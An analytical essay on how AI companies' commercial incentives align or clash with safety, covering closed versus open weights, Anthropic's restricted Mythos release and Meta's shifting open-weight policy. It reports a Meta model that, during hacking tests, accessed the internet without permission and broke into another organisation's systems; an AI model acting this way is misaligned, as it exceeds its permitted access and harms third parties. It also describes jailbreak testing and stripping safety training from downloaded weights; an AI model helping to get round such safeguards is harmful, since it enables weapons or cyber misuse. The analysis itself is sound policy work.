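# When AI companies' profit motives support safety, and what happens when they reverse

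## How a profit motive can produce safety

A company that has trained an advanced AI model usually keeps the model's weights to itself. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and a company that let everyone download the weights would have trouble charging for the model afterwards. So it keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access. This also stops criminals from downloading a dangerous tool, even if the company was only trying to protect its sales.

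AI companies sell access through interfaces they can monitor, check who their customers are, and charge some buyers more than others. They do these things largely to make money, but some of these practices also limit misuse. Commercial incentives change, though, and companies may drop a safeguard once it stops being profitable.

A model is closed-weight, or closed, if its weights stay private, and open-weight if anyone may download them. Customers use closed models through an app or an API (application programming interface), which carries requests from the customer's software to a model running on the developer's or a partner's computers. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access that starts with models outsiders cannot use at all, then moves through chat apps and API access to APIs that let customers train the model further on their own examples. All of these models count as closed.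 The next level is models with downloadable weights, and the last is models published together with their training data and code.

A company that offers its model through an API can refuse a request, watch for signs of misuse, limit how much a customer uses, or close the account. This kind of control is called API gating. It doesn't apply to someone who has the weights on a private machine. They can retrain the model to undo its safety training, or delete the code that blocks harmful uses, and no one can recall the copies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave much the same reasons in July 2026 for thinking open weights are potentially riskier than closed ones.

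How much it matters to keep a model's weights private depends on what the model can do. In its prospectus for investors, which ABC News quotes in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its most capable models could meaningfully help people trying to build chemical or biological weapons. It also acknowledged that its safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have already got around them. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't stop criminals from misusing a model through the company's own service, but it keeps the safeguards attached to the model and lets the company repair them.

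The stakes are highest for frontier models, which RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of their time. The abilities of such a model can also leak without anyone stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and the new model acquires some of the same abilities. An open letter from the technology industry, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, defends distillation as widely used and legitimate. Amodei says distillation at industrial scale can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, and he wants a crackdown on it. Both views can be right, because the technique is the same whether or not the owner of the first model has agreed to its use.

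### Why the company's choice and the public's seldom match

Markets reward some kinds of safety. If buyers can tell safe products from unsafe ones and prefer the safe ones, they pay less for unsafe products or refuse to buy them, which gives the makers a reason to improve them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) takes this argument from the law and economics of product safety, along with its main limitation, which is that it covers only harm to customers. Harm to anyone else is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a sale, so the seller has no financial reason to count it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, where the company collects a fee from the user and the harm falls on someone else.

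*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models the gap for firms that use AI and may suffer a security breach. If a breach has probability *p* and would cause the firm a loss of *L*, the firm's expected loss is *p* × *L*. If every dollar the firm loses comes with *e* dollars of loss to outsiders, the expected loss to everyone is (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*. A firm that counts only its own losses deploys at least as much risky AI as would be best for society, and often more.

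Suppose an AI company has a 2% chance each year of an incident that would cost it $50 million and cost outsiders four times as much. The company's expected loss is $1 million a year, and the outsiders' is $4 million. A safeguard that prevents the incident costs $3 million a year. That is less than the $5 million in total expected losses it would prevent, but the company would save only $1 million, so it declines. Now suppose the safeguard also attracts cautious customers who bring in $2.5 million a year in extra profit. The company now gains $3.5 million for its $3 million, so it adopts the safeguard. Outsiders are $4 million a year better off, even though the company still ignores their losses when it decides.

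More generally, a company that cares only about money adds protection until the next dollar spent saves or earns it less than a dollar. The public would want it to continue until the next dollar did less than a dollar's worth of good for everyone. These two stopping points would coincide only by chance. The company can also protect too much. Amodei himself calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders adapt such models to neglected languages, look for flaws in them, and use them to keep sensitive data on their own machines. A company that withholds the weights of a harmless model denies people these benefits, and their losses don't appear in its accounts.

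A supplier can invest too little in safety even when no outsider is involved. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancellations. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents. The supplier gains from a safer model only through the fees it can negotiate, which return only part of what the agencies save. In a simplified version where the supplier captures half the savings, $1 million of safety training that saves the agencies $1.6 million brings the supplier $0.8 million, so a profit-seeking supplier will not pay for it. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but excludes catastrophes.

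The gap grows very large with catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, imagined a cyberattack using an Anthropic model that does $5 trillion of damage, when he valued the company at $800 billion. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes his conclusion that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such disasters and objects that this is imprecise. Baker is right, because a measure that cut the chance of that attack by one percentage point would be worth up to $8 billion to the company. That is a real incentive, though at most 16% of the $50 billion the measure would be worth to the public. Insurance might make up some of the difference by charging companies yearly premiums for the risk of a rare disaster, but *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes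 the company's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The incentive also weakens when a security failure stays secret. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, points out that the public might never hear of a theft from an AI company, so users and national security could suffer while the company suffers no direct loss. A company has good commercial reasons to keep its weights from customers and rivals, but weaker ones to pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service, which is unlikely to start a competing business. A 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale. Stopping the most capable states would take level 5 and perhaps five years of research and development. The ratings are old, but the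 mismatch in incentives that the talk described does not depend on them.

### Safeguards that pay, and what can change

Whether a practice is profitable for the company is a separate question from whether it helps the public, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Helps the public | Does not help the public |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays the company** | Keeping the weights of a dangerous model private | Selling an image generator that will undress real people |
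| **Does not pay the company** | Promising to hold back a risky model even if rivals go ahead | Closing the accounts of researchers who test models for flaws |

A recent example of the bottom-left cell is from February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and removed the commitment that could have stopped a release, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that promises by one company alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The bottom-right cell contains mistakes. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that companies hunting for malicious users can get in the way of useful safety research. A company that does this also loses a paying customer. Such mistakes should be the easiest to correct because nobody gains from them.

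A practice in the top-left cell is a profit-backed safeguard, which lowers risk to others and which the company keeps because it also makes or saves money. The people who run the company may also care a great deal about safety. A reversal is a change in circumstances that makes it profitable for the same company to drop or weaken the safeguard. In the invented example, if the extra profit from cautious customers falls from $2.5 million to $1 million, the safeguard brings the company $2 million in total but costs $3 million. Outsiders would still lose $4 million a year without it, but the company's profit calculation has never included that loss.

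A company's motive, its practice, and the effect of that practice on safety can each change without the others. The effect changed in July 2026, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A company with closed models could keep guarding its weights for the same reasons as before and still protect the public less, because a criminal could now download a strong model elsewhere. Anthropic changed its practice when it dropped its promise, but by Kaplan's account the motive stayed the same. He called the new policy a renewed commitment to safety, because one company's pause does little good while its competitors keep moving quickly.

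A motive can also change well before anyone acts on it. The safeguard in the example starts losing money the day the profit falls, but managers may be slow to notice, or a contract may bind them for another year. Companies do revise such decisions, as Meta has done with its policy on publishing weights. Anyone who watches only the practice will learn of a reversal after it has happened.

Judging a safeguard of this kind takes four questions, best asked in this order:

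1. What does the practice protect against?
2. Who profits from it?
3. What would end that profit?
4. What rule would hold afterwards?

Keeping a model's weights private stops outsiders from removing its safeguards, but does much less to prevent misuse through the API. The developer profits from this for as long as customers will pay for a model they cannot download, which could end if a free rival matched its quality. Whether a rule would preserve the practice after that is the hardest question, because a rule that only describes what companies already do can seem adequate until they want to stop. Regulators still need to establish first that the practice protects people, since there is no point in a law that preserves one that no longer does.

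### Two starting positions

Some people who study AI companies think they are best treated as ordinary profit-seekers, whatever their founders believe. Frontier models cost so much that their developers depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who expect a return. A company that gave up too much revenue for safety would lose these backers to one that did not. On this view, a voluntary promise is more reliable the more a company would lose by breaking it. The fate of Anthropic's commitment fits this view well, as does the argument over open weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) says closed-model companies "stand to benefit" from closer scrutiny of their open competitors. A critic quoted by The Next Web attributed Anthropic's stance to competition between open weights and its economic strategy.

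Amodei answers that he has never sought a ban on open-weight models and that shielding American companies from competition "has never been my goal." The company's legal form gives him some support. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' money against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. But this duty leaves open how much money safety may cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the company is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" and will not slow down on its own. Downplaying that willingness implies that the company has some, but also that it presumably expects investors to dislike it. Treating such a company as a profit-seeker is a rule for planning and need not be a judgment of anyone's character,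 and if the rule is wrong, the result is some unnecessary law.

Others argue that the profit motive can be made to support safety. They point to cybersecurity, where breaches became expensive enough to sustain an industry that prevents them. If courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, and buyers can see which products are safe, then even a company that cares only about profit has reason to be careful. Tsoy's model partly supports this view. In it, competition among businesses that use an AI model generally pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's combined profit, and a legal minimum raises safety further. However, strict rules in the model also cut profits and may slow adoption or drive the AI supplier out of the market.

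The two camps agree that financial incentives influence companies, but disagree about how much of the harm a law can make a company pay for. When a chatbot gives a traveller bad advice, most of the harm falls on a customer who can complain, sue or go elsewhere, so the second position looks strong. It looks much weaker for Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack, where other people would bear more than four fifths of the damage even if the company paid the largest penalty any court could collect.

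## Telling safety motives from commercial ones: the restricted release of Claude Mythos

A company's motive for a safeguard matters to outsiders mainly because it determines how long the safeguard will last. If Anthropic keeps a model from the public because criminals could use it to break into computers, the restriction should last until the company can prevent that. If Anthropic is merely short of chips, the restriction should end when more chips arrive, even if the model is still as dangerous. Nobody outside the company can tell which motive is behind the restriction on the day it is announced. Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because commentators proposed rival explanations for its restricted release in April 2026, and by December there was enough evidence to compare them.

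### What Anthropic announced

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it would not offer the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the credits, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a chunk of text about as long as a word).

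Anthropic said it restricted the release because of the danger of cyberattacks. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no interest in using them safely, and it wanted defenders to have a head start.

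Anthropic said it had no plans to release Mythos Preview widely, but that it would offer models of the same class to everyone once it had safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs." It did not promise to wait until developers had fixed the flaws. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first.

### Four explanations

The evidence of danger was strong, though much of it came from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's comparison of Mythos Preview with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it got 181 working attacks. Willison checked the OpenBSD flaw himself in the public record of code changes and found a recent fix among lines about 27 years old.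 He also quotes maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who had noticed that AI-written bug reports, until recently mostly worthless, had become good. They were talking about AI models in general, so their testimony doesn't depend on Anthropic's claims about Mythos.

Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, asked outside experts for their opinions partly because his fiancé works at Anthropic. In his article *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called the project "really necessary" and expected open-weight models to catch up at finding bugs in about six months. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, was less sure how large the advance was. Anthropic had not published how often the model mistook sound code for faulty code,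 and the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller models that anyone could use, which would make the restriction less useful. But Aisle's result doesn't refute the Firefox comparison, which measured how often each model could build a working attack.

Others thought Anthropic had too little computing power to serve the public. On the day of the announcement, Ben Pouladian argued in *The Compute Confession* (2026) that the real constraint was hardware and that the price list was the most important document Anthropic had published. The policy writer Anton Leicht reports in *Cut Off* that Anthropic was so short of computing power that it sought spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including one owned by its rival xAI.

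Giving away $100 million of usage doesn't rule out a shortage of chips. Even if the partners had spent all of it on input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens, it would have bought 4 trillion tokens. Platformer reports that Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion in a single month. Anthropic could easily have had enough chips for 50 partners and far too few for everyone.

A third possible motive was fear of distillation. Leicht argues that a developer cannot recover its research costs if rivals need only six months to copy each model, so he expects companies to become more selective about their customers. Anthropic didn't give this reason in its April announcement. It also counts slightly against this motive that one of the partners is Google, which builds competing models. But a contract can forbid copying, and Anthropic's public complaints have been about developers in authoritarian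 countries.

The last explanation is that Anthropic restricted the model for publicity. Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", although he expected the caution to be justified in this case. Schneier complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel", as it would in an advertisement. Still, publicity explains the dramatic announcement better than it explains why Anthropic turned away customers. Anthropic might have restricted the model quietly if it had not accidentally leaked the model's existence two weeks earlier.

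These explanations lead to different predictions about when the public would get the model, and about what Anthropic would go on restricting afterwards.

| Explanation | When the public should get the model | What should stay restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | When developers have patched the flaws, or when safeguards can block attacks | The ability to hack |
| Too few chips | When chips arrive or the model becomes cheaper to run | The amount of use, whatever the subject |
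| Distillation | When Anthropic can detect and stop copying | Bulk use by suspicious customers |
| Publicity | When the attention fades, or when a public launch would attract more | Nothing |

### What happened by December

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching them. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos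 5 came without the safeguards against hacking, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes its users as a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

Anthropic therefore did not wait for the patches. It released the model with safeguards, as it had said in April that it would, but the timing invites suspicion. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On 9 June it said that it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were now robust enough for a general release. Perhaps the first statement meant only that the work was unfinished. Outsiders competing for rewards spent over 1,000 hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards on any request. But Britain's AI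 Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

Commercial pressure in June favoured release. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026) notes that the expansion came a day after Anthropic disclosed that it had confidentially filed for a possible sale of shares to the public. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to want a leading product that everyone can buy. That pressure may have made Anthropic readier to call its safeguards adequate, but it does not explain why the company kept the blocks on hacking, which made the product less useful.

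Anthropic was also short of chips, but that cannot explain why it sold Fable 5 to anybody and Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. They are the same model at the same price, and an answer from one presumably takes about as much computing power as an answer from the other. The price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, was 60% lower than Mythos Preview's, as one would expect if the new models were cheaper to run. Anthropic still planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for it separately until the company had enough capacity.

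The distillation explanation fits the timing better, since the public release came with a classifier against copying. But a classifier against hacking arrived the same day, so the timing alone doesn't show which one Anthropic had been waiting for. The remaining restrictions are better evidence. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions run without the classifiers intervening, and in those sessions Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5. Someone trying to copy the model could therefore access most of its abilities until Anthropic noticed, whereas the classifiers were meant to block all the abilities relevant to hacking. In the company's own tests, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks.

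The US government forced Anthropic to suspend both models on 12 June, so the suspension is not evidence about the company's own motives. Anthropic kept separate public and vetted versions afterwards. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that in November the company offered that model only to vetted organisations, at $8 and $40 per million tokens, while the public version, Fable 5.2, was again the same underlying model with safeguards. In October Anthropic had also set up three levels of vetted access to the advanced cyber abilities of its models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which is in a class below Mythos. Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on one test of hacking ability, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thus extended the restriction to a lower class of model once that class could hack as well as Mythos, which fits a fear of cyberattacks much better than a shortage of chips.

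Anthropic could have dropped the restriction once it had the attention, if publicity had been the only purpose. Instead, in June it passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model and admitted that false alarms would frustrate some users. But a commercial motive for keeping the restriction may have developed too. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws and now runs on Mythos 5.2, and the product is presumably worth more while most people cannot use that model directly.

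A sincere motive doesn't make a restriction effective. Quartz (2026) reported that a small group of users got into Mythos Preview without permission on the day it was announced, through what Anthropic said was a third-party vendor's system. Schneier also doubted that 50 companies could stand in for the whole research community. He worried most about medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks, whose software the model probably handled less well, but where an attacker with specialist knowledge could use the model effectively.

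### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI soon restricted its own models in much the same way, which suggests that Anthropic's decision did not stem from a problem peculiar to Anthropic. According to Schneier, OpenAI said within about a week of the Mythos announcement that it would not release GPT-5.4-Cyber to the general public. Leicht reports that its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also went only to selected users, through an initiative called Daybreak. He had thought OpenAI preferred broad releases, so he took this as a sign that Anthropic's decision was neither a fluke nor marketing.

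That inference is weaker than it looks. A company whose rival has just attracted a lot of attention with a dangerous model has a reason to announce one of its own, and Schneier introduces OpenAI's decision with "Not to be outdone". OpenAI probably also gave up less than Anthropic did, because most customers can do without a cybersecurity model, whereas Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that almost anyone would have found useful.

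Google first restricted a small model, limiting Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners in July 2026. It said that attackers could use the same technology and that defenders should have a head start, as quoted in Paganini's *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* (2026). A chip shortage is an unlikely reason for the restriction, because the model's selling points were speed and low cost, according to ThaiCERT's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026).

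Google's decision to restrict its flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to interpret. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that on 30 September Google said it would withhold the model from the public for now. Selected cyberdefenders got it first through the Fairwind Program. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports Google's reasons, which were that it was still adjusting the safeguards with early testers and was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release. Google planned to give defenders and its own staff a version without the safeguards against hacking.

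The wait lasted 13 days, compared with nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers were getting access. In the Gemini app, access went to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (Oberoi, 2026).

Thirteen days is far too short for the world's developers to patch much, but it could be long enough to finish safeguards that were nearly ready. A chip shortage again seems unlikely to be the main reason, because a company that can't meet demand doesn't usually offer a discount, and Zorz reports an introductory price of $2 and $10 per million tokens, half the later rate.

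Publicity is harder to rule out. Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's flagship was already conspicuously late at the beginning of September. A Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes the October release as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic. By announcing a limited release first, Google could publish impressive test scores two weeks before most customers could try the model. Google may also have been worried about hackers. The delay cost so little that it would have made sense for either reason.

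### When several motives point the same way

Leicht thinks that security fears, scarce computing power and government involvement reinforce one another. Often more than one of them would be enough by itself to explain a company's behaviour, which makes its motives hard to infer.

Suppose a company could earn $60 million by releasing a new model to the public now. It expects the release to cost it $90 million in lawsuits and lost contracts because criminals would use the model in attacks, $70 million because the model would take chips away from existing customers, and $20 million because rivals would copy it. The expected loss from attacks or from the chip shortage would be enough on its own to stop the release, but the loss from copying would not, because it is less than $60 million.

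Then the company gets more chips, which removes the $70 million cost. It still holds the model back, because attacks and copying would cost it $110 million. The chip shortage would have stopped the release on its own, so it would be wrong to conclude that the shortage never mattered. Later the company builds safeguards that cut the expected cost of attacks to $10 million. Attacks and copying would now cost $30 million in total, so it releases the model. A restriction with several sufficient motives is harder to reverse than a restriction with only one, because it lasts until the company has lost enough of them.

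By the same reasoning, events after June are good evidence that fear of cyberattacks was enough to keep the hacking abilities restricted, but they do not show that it was the only sufficient reason in April, when Anthropic may also have had too few chips for a public release.

A commercial motive alongside a safety motive doesn't prove bad faith. A surgeon who earns a fee for an operation isn't necessarily lying when she says the patient needs it. Before accusing her of lying, we would want evidence that she recommends the operation to healthy people. For Anthropic, the equivalent would be evidence that it knew the model was harmless, or that it released the model knowing its own condition for release was unmet. The two June statements about safeguards come closest to the second kind of evidence, but the test results make an innocent reading at least as plausible.

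### A test to reuse

Anyone can apply the same method to another restricted release:

1. List the explanations that could each be enough, and write down what event would end the restriction if that explanation were the only true one. Do this before the event happens, because almost any outcome can be made to fit afterwards.
2. Find the condition that the company itself set for a wider release, and check whether it had met that condition when the release came.
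3. Look at what the company still restricts after it has opened the rest. Two versions of one model at the same price are ideal, because the cost of running them cannot explain why only some people may buy one of them.
4. Estimate what the restriction costs the company. Nine weeks without public sales of a leading model, followed by months of blocked requests, is better evidence of a serious worry than 13 days.
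5. Compare a competitor with different commercial problems, and allow for the possibility that it is imitating the first company.

If the evidence fits two explanations for the restriction, a regulator should plan for the one under which the restriction would end sooner, because the worst result of a wrong guess would then be an unnecessary rule.

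## Closed weights: why companies keep them and why they release them

Anthropic could sell Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because it kept the weights of the model behind both private. Other restrictions on who may use a model, and for what, also depend on keeping its weights private. Companies decide whether to do this for each new model, and they don't always make the same choice. Meta changed course twice in 2026.

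### What private weights prevent

In April 2026 Meta put a new model, Muse Spark, into its chatbot, Meta AI, but did not release the weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes how the company tries to stop users from getting the chatbot's help with a biological weapon. Meta has trained the model to refuse, and other software around the model can reject the question. Meta also looks for people who keep trying, and it assesses what users ask over long periods, because a month of related questions might reveal a plan that would be hard to see in a single question about growing bacteria.

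When someone downloads such a model's weights, only the first of these protections comes with them, because the filters and the monitoring are separate systems on the company's computers. The downloader can then train the refusals away, which takes far less computing power than training the model did. A successful attacker would have something similar to the "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark that Meta's staff tested, which had never had safety training, and could question it without anyone else seeing.

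Keeping weights private doesn't prevent all misuse, as Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus. When Meta tested Muse Spark with an automated attacker that adapted its messages over a conversation, 44.6% of the attacks got the model to break the content rules. The test excluded the chatbot's extra protections, but it suggests that determined people can often misuse a model without its weights. An outside team also found a handful of ways around the safeguards before the launch. Meta fixed most of them in the chatbot, but it could not have fixed them in copies on other people's computers.

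### Why nobody can undo a release

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of a later version as Muse Spark Open. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists four places to download them and seven companies that offer the model through their own APIs. The weights consist of 816 billion numbers, called parameters. At one byte each they take up 816 gigabytes, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive. The model uses about 5% of its parameters for each token, and Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

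Meta could ask the download sites to remove the files, but it could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded. If it published a safer version, a criminal would keep the old one. The licence forbids some uses, which helps only if Meta can find out who is breaking it.

A company that wrongly keeps a harmless model private can publish it next month, but it can't take back a dangerous model once the weights are public. Suppose that publishing a model would bring the public $100 million of benefits a year, but that there is a 5% chance researchers will discover, during the first year, a use of it that would do $4 billion of harm if the weights were public. Waiting a year costs the public $100 million and avoids an expected $200 million of harm, so the company should wait.

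This calculation assumes that researchers could find the danger while the model was still closed. If they could find it only by experimenting freely with the weights, waiting would just postpone the problem. The harm from a mistaken release may also shrink with time, because an old model is less useful to hackers once developers have patched the software flaws it can find. But there is no similar fix if the model provides a working recipe for a chemical weapon.

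### Could restricting open models make people less safe?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a July 2024 essay that open models are safer than closed ones, Time reported. He reasoned that outsiders can examine and improve an open model, which should reduce accidental harm, and wrote that open-source software had "historically" been more secure for this reason. He expected governments and large companies to limit deliberate harm by using their own AI, with far more computing power, to police smaller actors who misused open models.

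The comparison with software is only partly right. A programmer can find the faulty line in open-source code and users can install the correction, but nobody can read 816 billion numbers this way. Researchers who have the weights can study a model's internal calculations, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. They may well find flaws that the developer missed, but they can't make a criminal install the fix.

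The argument about policing is strongest for cybersecurity, where a defender with a better model can find and fix flaws before an attacker does. It is much weaker for biology. A government with a thousand times as many computers as a terrorist group may detect an outbreak sooner, but it can't undo the infections that have already happened.

By August 2026 Zuckerberg was putting more weight on a different danger, the concentration of power. His *The Future is for Everyone* calls balance of power "the foundation of safety". ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes his warning that everyone else will be worse off if a few people, businesses or governments, or "AI itself", control superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human abilities. This is a serious objection to closed models, because a company that can cut off a criminal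 can also cut off a critic or a competitor. But the models Meta releases are weaker than the ones it keeps, so releasing them only slightly corrects the imbalance he describes.

The hardest objection to answer is that restricting one company's model achieves nothing if people can download an equally good one from another. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) ranks Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models with public weights, so a criminal looking for the most capable free model in October did not need Meta's. Lambert also estimates that, without Muse Spark Open and another new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. If American companies stopped publishing weights, many businesses would presumably use Chinese models instead, whose developers may have done less safety work.

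Meta's tests in April support this objection. On tasks related to producing and using biological weapons, Muse Spark scored 50.0 and an unnamed open model scored 56.3. The two tied on the practical side of carrying out an attack, and Muse Spark scored higher on chemical weapons, 66.7 to 53.3. Anyone could therefore already download a model with roughly comparable abilities in these areas.

However, only a company that is following others can use this defence. The first developer to publish a model with a new dangerous ability can't say that criminals already had it. And the followers can repeat the argument indefinitely, each pointing to the last release, even if the first one was a mistake. Zuckerberg has accepted that there is a limit, saying on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to open-source (Fortune, 2025). Amodei also favours publishing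 models without dangerous capabilities, so they disagree mostly about where the limit lies and who should decide when a model has crossed it.

### What a company gains and loses by publishing

The main commercial cost of publishing a model's weights is lost sales of access to the model. Any other company with enough computers can then offer the same model at a price that doesn't have to cover the cost of training it.

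Companies gain from releasing weights in four main ways. First, a free model can increase sales of its complements, which are products that sell better when models are cheap, such as computer chips. Second, developers who get used to a company's free model may later pay for its better one. Third, a free model hurts rivals by forcing down the prices they can charge. Fourth, releasing weights can earn political goodwill. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, expects Meta's commitment to open models to give it an argument for government support, particularly because Zuckerberg presents them as America's answer to China.

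The table gives invented figures for a company deciding whether to publish its best model now or wait until it has a better one to sell.

| Yearly effect of publishing on profit ($ million) | While the model is the company's best | After a better model replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales of access | −200 | −40 |
| Cheaper complements | +60 | +40 |
| Developers' loyalty | +50 | +30 |
| Weaker rivals | +30 | +10 |
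| Political goodwill | +10 | +10 |
| **Total** | **−50** | **+50** |

The company keeps the weights private at first and publishes them after launching the better model. By then most of its paying customers have moved on, so publishing loses it little revenue. The old model is as capable as before. If publishing it would cause outsiders $300 million a year of expected harm, that would be a reason not to publish in either period, but the company leaves this harm out of its calculation.

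A free rival model of equal quality can cause the same reversal, because the company will lose the sales whether or not it releases its weights. By then, however, keeping the weights closed protects the public less. A reversal caused by the company's own new model is more worrying, because there may be no equivalent model available to download.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta used to have unusually little to lose from free models. It launched its open-weight Llama models in February 2023 and earned its money elsewhere, mostly from advertising. In his 2024 essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*, Zuckerberg described Meta's business as building services for people. He wanted to be sure that no competitor's closed system could restrict what Meta built. A company in that position can use a good free model as an inexpensive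 input to its services.

The first sign of a change came a year later, in Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter about superintelligence. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and gave safety as the reason (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*). Meta was also spending heavily on a new AI laboratory under its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Meta released the laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept it closed. Fortune (2026) described it as mainly an in-house tool, at least for the moment. Meta's shares rose 6% that day, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), although investors may simply have been glad that Meta had a competitive model again.

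In July Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 through an API, which gave it a new reason to keep the weights closed. On 5 August it disclosed that, during tests of its hacking ability, the model had accessed the internet without permission and broken into another organisation's systems. Two days later the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Zuckerberg a letter questioning Meta's containment of its models and its reduction of safety guardrails during testing.

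Three days after that letter, Meta announced that it was returning to open models. It published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop, and said that in the coming weeks it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model it sold. Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether models met them.

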